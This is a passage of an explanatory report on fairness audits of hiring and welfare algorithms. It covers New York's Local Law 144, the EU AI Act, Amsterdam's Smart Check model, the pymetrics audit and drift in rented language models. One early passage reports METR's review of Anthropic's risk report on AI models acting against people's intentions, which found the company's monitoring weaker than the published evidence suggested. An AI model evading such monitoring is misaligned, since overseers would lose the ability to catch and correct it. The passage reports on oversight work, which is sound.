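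Companies also worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or having them work under contract in a secure room. Cryptographic methods may also reduce what an auditor needs to see. But for a fairness audit, the company's records are often more useful than the model's internals. Querying the model can show how it treats two applicants, but it can't show whether the managers' ratings it was trained on were biased.

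A recent review illustrates how unpublished material can change an outsider's judgement, although it dealt with safety rather than fairness. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report and could not check it independently. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

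Anthropic has since given METR much wider access. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their publications and can remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data.

Better access for the auditor does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose these redactions and published a table of the evidence it could and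 could not discuss, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York has the best-documented experience with compulsory bias audits. Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

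If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for the groups and combinations of groups that the law lists. If the tool scores people instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

Using the median can hide a large difference. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of those are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.33. The auditor can comply with the rules without calculating the second figure. The auditor also does not have to run the tool, because a table of past results is enough. That is less than the minimum set out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

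In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the definition, and need not publish their reasons.

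An employer with no posted audit might therefore use no such tool, use one in a way the law does not cover, or be violating the law, and a job seeker cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the posted ratios were above 0.8, and suggest that employers' discretion may partly explain this. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law does not apply.

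The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also had trouble telling these cases apart. It reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, a gap too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the compliance reviews and the handling of complaints.

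According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), part of the problem was that the department struggled to identify violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them. An employer that did not disclose its tool was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that posted an incomplete audit.

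According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, so it is not yet clear how much of its effort will go into hiring. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could provide evidence that the posted ratios do not.

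The fines are modest for a large employer. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for 100 days could cost up to $149,000, plus penalties for each candidate who received no notice. Even so, an employer that expects the city to miss most violations has little financial reason to post an audit that might embarrass it.

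### The EU's conformity assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to sell a high-risk system must first complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and credit scoring systems, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The Act requires an outside body to take part mainly for certain biometric systems.

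The deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law regulates. A provider that substantially modifies its system has to repeat the assessment.

A hiring tool can therefore reach the European market without an outsider having looked at its bias tests. The EU requires a much broader examination than New York's few ratios, but it lets the provider carry it out, while New York requires an independent auditor. The provider must keep its documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. They can order it to correct or withdraw the system, and fines can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. These powers could make providers accountable, but only if the authorities check the documentation. New York's experience suggests that regulators should do this without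 waiting for complaints.

Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more precise. When a provider follows a harmonised European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so following it creates no such presumption. Providers preparing for 2027 have to decide for themselves which measures and thresholds will satisfy the law.

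### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 excludes auditors who helped develop or use the tool, and those who work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, at any point during the audit. The company can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit, so an auditor who fails a tool may lose that client and deter others. The auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection that issued "passes" but no published failures may have seen only good tools, or its clients may have kept the failures to themselves, and published audits alone can't show which.

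The same problem affects audits of the largest AI developers in the United States. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, and in September there were still no standards for what evaluators embedded in a company may see or must report (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

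The consulting firm Accenture is the first embedded evaluator under Anthropic's programme. Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An arrangement of this size appears not to meet the financial criterion. Anthropic acknowledges that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet.

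METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has some reason to avoid a quarrel. Guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the findings, would reduce this pressure.

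There is good evidence from environmental auditing that the way auditors are hired affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Calculating an impact ratio involves more judgement than taking a smokestack reading, which makes rechecking harder but also gives an auditor more ways to please a client. A regulator could copy the design for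 hiring tools by charging every vendor a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

### After a failed audit

An internal audit can stop a launch only if management agrees. In the procedure Raji and colleagues describe, auditors and engineers write a repair plan, which leaders use to decide whether to deploy the system. A company can strengthen the audit by deciding in advance that a result below a set threshold blocks the release unless a named executive overrules it in writing. The executive then has to defend a specific decision if a regulator or court asks about it.

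METR's reviews have had some effect without any formal power over releases. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that took those changes into account. However, a revised report does not necessarily mean a safer model, and the review's effect depended on Anthropic's willingness to respond.

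Under Local Law 144, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.40 can post it and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any particular response to an audit's results. The employer still risks a lawsuit under discrimination law, in which the posted ratio could serve as evidence. The city penalises a missing audit but not a bad result, which gives employers a reason to argue that their tool falls outside the law.

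If a tool fails the audit, a better rule would require the employer to investigate and either justify the difference or correct it by a fixed date. The auditor would then test the corrected version on applications the vendor has not seen, because a vendor that knows the old test cases can adjust the model to pass them.

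## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, evaluated from start to finish

Amsterdam ran most of these checks on a single model, Smart Check, and cancelled it after the last one. Smart Check scored welfare applications to select which ones officials should investigate. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it because the city gave a team of journalists its code, several versions of the model and internal documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' tests.

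### Why the city wanted a model

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the team's article for MIT Technology Review. The city wanted a model that would send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

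Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city aimed more to keep vulnerable residents out of debt than to catch fraudsters. People who receive too much assistance have to pay it back, and the city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Amsterdam began work on its model in 2019, as the Netherlands was learning of the harm done by a similar system. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. It resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam's officials thought they could avoid a repeat by testing their model for bias and publishing what they did.

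### A readable model and its training data

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read directly. In its simplest form, it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. With 15 inputs, the score *s* comes from

log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>15</sub>(*x*<sub>15</sub>)

An official can look up how much an applicant's assets added to the score without needing LIME or Shapley values. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

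The inputs included assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes, the last because they are a likely proxy for ethnicity. Other inputs could still act as proxies, and the 15 curves would not show whether they did.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, before a flagged application could be refused, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

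The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether officials had found the case "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports identifies two weaknesses in these data. First, the city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices. Second, more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

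### The Participation Council's objections

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other members. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarises three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Its broadest objection was that the city would process every applicant's personal data to find a small number of irregularities. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council wrote, so the method was disproportionate.

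The developers removed age and cut the number of variables, which addressed part of the first objection. These changes could not resolve the objection about proportionality, because the city would still score everyone. The council stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The elected city council, which had the power to end the project, learned of the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

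### Choosing a fairness measure

openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's general guide, tells developers to choose a fairness definition with the help of a decision tree. For Smart Check, the city chose the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected equal precision because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency and not its effect on vulnerable groups.

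The choice matters, as the journalists' figures for the original model show:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken.

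The city's measure has the practical advantage that testers can calculate it by investigating only the flagged cases. To calculate the false positive rate in the third row, they also need to know how many unflagged applicants deserved no investigation.

But it can treat innocent applicants unequally. The table implies that officials judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to merit investigation. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

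### The first tests and the correction

The city first tested the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

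The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' biases were the opposite of the model's: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

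In the standard version of this technique, the weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases and 400 of 1,000 Western cases are investigation-worthy. The expected number is 500 in each group, so each investigation-worthy case gets a weight of 500/600, or 0.83, if the person is non-Western and 500/400, or 1.25, if the person is Western. After weighting, half of each group is investigation-worthy, and the model is less likely to treat an input that is common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign. The developers need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, even though it is not an input to the model.

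After reweighting, the groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, both by Western nationality and by Dutch citizenship. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. After an update in September 2025, two years after the pilot, the entry still contained that claim and gave no pilot results.

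The city did not try to reduce the gap between men and women. The correction substantially widened the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which makes sense because flags against Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorems support.

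The journalists also found that, among applicants who did not merit investigation, the model had been more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not known this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the model by nationality overall might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. The totals the city later gave the journalists covered eight characteristics separately but no combinations of them, so they can't show whether he was right.

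### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while openresearch.amsterdam gives April as the start. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot was also apparently the first test of the correction on applications the developers had not seen before choosing it.

The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, although the city had built it to send fewer. It was barely better than caseworkers at identifying cases that merited investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

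The journalists think the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for live applications, because a much smaller share of them merited investigation than in the training data. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of live applications do, and nothing else differs. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives live odds of about 0.1, or a probability of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of meriting investigation, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94. The true difference was probably smaller, since caseworkers' flags are only a rough guide to how many applications deserve a closer look.

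A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have fixed the reversal, whose cause nobody has established. The weights balanced one set of past cases and could have overcorrected with a different mix of applicants.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of 22%. The z-test gives a *z* of 1.4, well within what chance could produce. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the gap would still be 22%, but *z* would be 2.1, just past the usual threshold.

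### The decision to stop and the dispute over the results

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

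The city and the journalists describe the outcome differently. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The city's and the journalists' accounts of bias are closer than they seem, because a test can find a gap in the sample and still leave doubt about whether it would persist. They do conflict on false positives. If the model flagged more people and was right about as often as before, it must have wrongly flagged more people, so the city must have used a different baseline or measure. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their method and data, while the city's summary gives no figures.

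The city could have prevented this dispute by randomly assigning half of the applications in the pilot to caseworkers working without the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, but a reviewer's judgment is not independent if they already know the model's output.

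European data protection law prevented the journalists from seeing individual applicants' records, so they wrote tests that the city ran on the real data, and the city returned only totals. This let outsiders check the model without exposing anyone's file, but they had to trust the city's numbers. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The journalists found no sign of manipulation and considered the results substantively the same, but better record-keeping would have avoided the doubt.

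### Whether the system should exist

Testing gave the city a documented reason to stop before Smart Check became routine, although some people in the pilot had already faced investigations because of it. Without the pilot, officials would have had only the reweighted model's favourable results and would probably have gone ahead.

The critics' case did not depend on those results. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what citizens will do. He asked why the city did not build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Proportionality, however, does depend partly on evidence. The city would have had a strong reply to the Participation Council if the pilot had shown that the model spared many innocent people an investigation, but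 it did not show this.

Stopping the model also left the caseworkers' bias in place. The city's own analysis had found the old process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to that process was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

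The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has it. He described a plan to check randomly chosen applications as well as those that raise suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, and so whether caseworkers suspect some groups more than their error rates justify.

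## Why passing an evaluation does not guarantee later behaviour

After reweighting, Smart Check looked balanced in Amsterdam's own tests but showed the opposite of its original bias on live applications. This can happen even if testers make no mistakes, because they test a limited number of cases from one population, on one version of the model, with one set of rules for using its output, and any of these can differ later.

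### How much a sample can rule out

A tester who wants to know a model's selection rate for one group can use Hoeffding's inequality to find a number of cases that is large enough whatever the true rate is. If the tester draws *n* cases independently, *p* is the true rate and *p̂* the observed one, then

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>

For a margin ε of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the right side must equal 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 cases. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number. The inequality gives a conservative estimate, and the usual normal approximation gives only about 2,400 cases when the rate is near 50%. Both numbers are for one rate in one group. Only qualified applicants count towards a true positive rate, so if 30% of the group is qualified, the tester needs about 15,400 applicants from that group to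 get 4,600 qualified ones.

A model can pass a fairness test because the test included too few people to reliably detect a gap between groups. *KAISEN* (2026), which deals with models that predict medical risks, estimates how often a standard test would detect a true gap of five points between two groups' error rates. With 500 patients in each group the chance is 9%, and with 8,000 it is 73%. The median subgroup in the paper's benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

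In the smallest groups, which fall into Ferrara's no-power zone, no result could count as evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where this limit lies. For instance, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so even rejecting all four doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same 15-point gap in groups of different sizes. The test detected it in about 9% of runs with five people and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as which features the model uses and the organisation's past behaviour. That seems right, although it leaves the auditor to rely on judgement.

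Ruling out rarer faults requires even larger samples. After the 3,000 tests of the income rule without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1,000 in a million decisions. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

All these figures are averages over the population, and an average gives no information about the worst input. Suppose a screener misreads every CV with a particular two-column layout, which one applicant in 2,000 uses. A random test of 3,000 CVs has a 22% chance of including none of them. If it includes one or two, the measured failure rate will be tiny, even though the screener fails everyone who uses that layout. A tester who suspected the problem could find it with one CV. In Tan's credit simulations, deliberate searching also found far more violations than random sampling did. But a search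 that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

### When the applicants change

The sampling formulas assume that future cases come from the population the tester sampled. If they come from a different one, an unchanged model can start to fail a fairness test.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse what happens when the base rate changes by different amounts in different groups. A group's selection rate depends on its base rate *p* and the model's two error rates:

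selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

The screening model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The share of qualified applicants in group B could later fall from 30% to 20%, perhaps because a competitor has started to recruit the best of them.

| | Group A | Group B when tested | Group B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
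| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 50% |

The model still satisfies equalized odds, but its impact ratio and its precision for group B have both fallen. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this pattern is general. When base rates change, equal error rates stay equal, but equal selection rates almost always become unequal. The exceptions are models no better than chance and changes that happen to cancel out.

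They therefore suggest that equal error rates are an attractive criterion where base rates are likely to move. This is only partly reassuring for employers, since US regulators have traditionally looked at selection rates. The proof also assumes that, within each group, later qualified applicants resemble earlier qualified ones, and likewise for unqualified applicants. If everyone starts polishing their CVs with the same chatbot, qualified and unqualified applicants may become harder to tell apart, which would change the error rates.

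A sudden change in conditions can make a model unusable. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite a sepsis detection model that produced 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, when patients' characteristics and symptoms changed. Its users temporarily switched it off.

The employer cannot tell from selection rates alone which kind of change has happened. A drop from 38% to 32% in group B could mean that the applicant pool has changed, with the base rate falling from 30% to 20% and the error rates staying the same. It could also mean that the base rate is still 30% but the model now rejects more of the qualified applicants, with a true positive rate that has fallen to 60%, since 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 is also 0.32. The employer needs outcomes to distinguish the two cases, and it usually has outcomes only for the people it hired.

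### The pymetrics audit and the later hiring data

The hiring vendor pymetrics built the best-documented example of models that passed a fairness test and then produced unequal results. Job applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's high-performing employees, typically 50 to 100 people, from a comparison group in its own database. The model did not use race or sex.

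The company tested each model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each category. The model had to meet the four-fifths rule at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If it failed, staff searched for another version that passed. The company's policy was not to deploy a model if they found none.

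In 2020, pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this process. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe how they tried to protect their independence. The money went to the university as a grant, arrived before the researchers delivered any findings, and did not limit their right to publish unfavourable ones. They read the source code and examined the working files for seven models built for real clients. The company had picked five of the seven at random from recent work, and one model came with its full data.

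The code calculated impact ratios correctly. The auditors then supplied skewed training data to try to get a biased model through, but the software either produced a model that passed or refused to continue. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

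In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, writing that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This was a broad conclusion to draw from seven models and one reference group, although they carefully listed what they had excluded. They had not examined combinations of race and sex, whether the games predicted job performance, or the company's yearly re-tests on real applicants. They also said they could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any given job.

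Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They counted adverse impact when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (White: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
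| Ratio to the pooled White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Aggregate of the ratios within positions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The pooled ratios pass the four-fifths rule, as they did in the company's own earlier research. The 10.6% refers only to the 772 of 1,746 positions with enough data to assess the effect on Black applicants. Without the statistical correction, the figure would be 17.6%. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of all applicants did not state theirs, so the researchers expect they undercounted the affected positions and people.

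Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, goes further than the paper by saying that the system discriminated in these positions. The paper notes that adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants were affected, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications from Black applicants, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

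Nobody has established why the ratios were lower for these positions. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the same business need. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how accurately the models judged them, and they did not know how employers used the recommendations.

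Several explanations fit the evidence. The people who applied for a particular job may have differed from the bias group, as the auditors had feared. A model that barely passed could also fall below 0.8 in a new sample by chance, though the statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the 82 positions. The cut-offs also differed, because Bommasani and colleagues counted every score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation, while pymetrics had tested its models at percentiles of the scores. The company said it replaced any deployed model that failed a re-test, but neither paper establishes how often it did so.

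The two studies are compatible. The auditors confirmed that the company ran its test properly, and the later researchers measured what happened to other people. An employer that read only the audit could easily have mistaken it for evidence of what happened to those people.

### When a provider changes the model

Like many vendors, pymetrics built and ran its own models. An employer that rents a language model from another company has less control, because that company can change or withdraw the model after the audit.

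In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how much this matters with 248,400 calls to language models over 13 months. Each call asked a model whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

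Only a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its pattern of preferences had changed. The extra investment it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and its initial preference for founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared. Together, the changes in the nine effects that Facchini tracked were larger than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.005). No single change was conclusive under the strictest test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not any particular change.

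The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers, but its size and form varied. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. The newer model funded them 33 percentage points more often and gave them €9,403 more. An auditor who tracked only investment size would have reported a large improvement.

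Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. Facchini used it as a large, easily measured effect for testing how long an audit result lasts. The 2025 records do not show which model answered each call, and three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor, including DeepSeek's, also span a year in which other things may have changed.

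Providers give little warning of such changes. Facchini found that their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although their standard period was six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash under the old name, and announced this in a changelog. Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York can rely on a bias audit for a year, longer than any of these notice periods.

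### What employers do with the score

Even if the applicants and the model stay the same, an employer can use the output in a way the evaluator did not test, most simply by moving the cut-off. Suppose scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that selects half of group A gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer has fewer vacancies the next year and raises the cut-off so that only 10% of group A pass, the ratio falls to 0.69, and at 2% it is about 0.61. The company pymetrics let clients choose their own cut-offs, and some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two.

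People can also create a gap that the model does not have. Suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, recruiters reject 5 of the recommended applicants and accept 10 whom the model had turned down. In group B, they reject 15 and accept 2. They end up selecting 55 applicants from group A and 37 from group B, a ratio of 0.67, though the model's ratio was 1. Overrides can also narrow a gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following a hiring algorithm led employers to better or less conventional candidates. They also cite one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people judging alone.

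Employers often use several tools in a row, which can compound small gaps between groups. Suppose a CV screener advances 60% of group A and 51% of group B, and a video assessment then advances 50% of the remaining applicants in group A and 42.5% of those in group B. Each tool has a selection ratio of 0.85 and passes the four-fifths rule. Together they advance 30% of group A and 21.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.72, which fails the rule.

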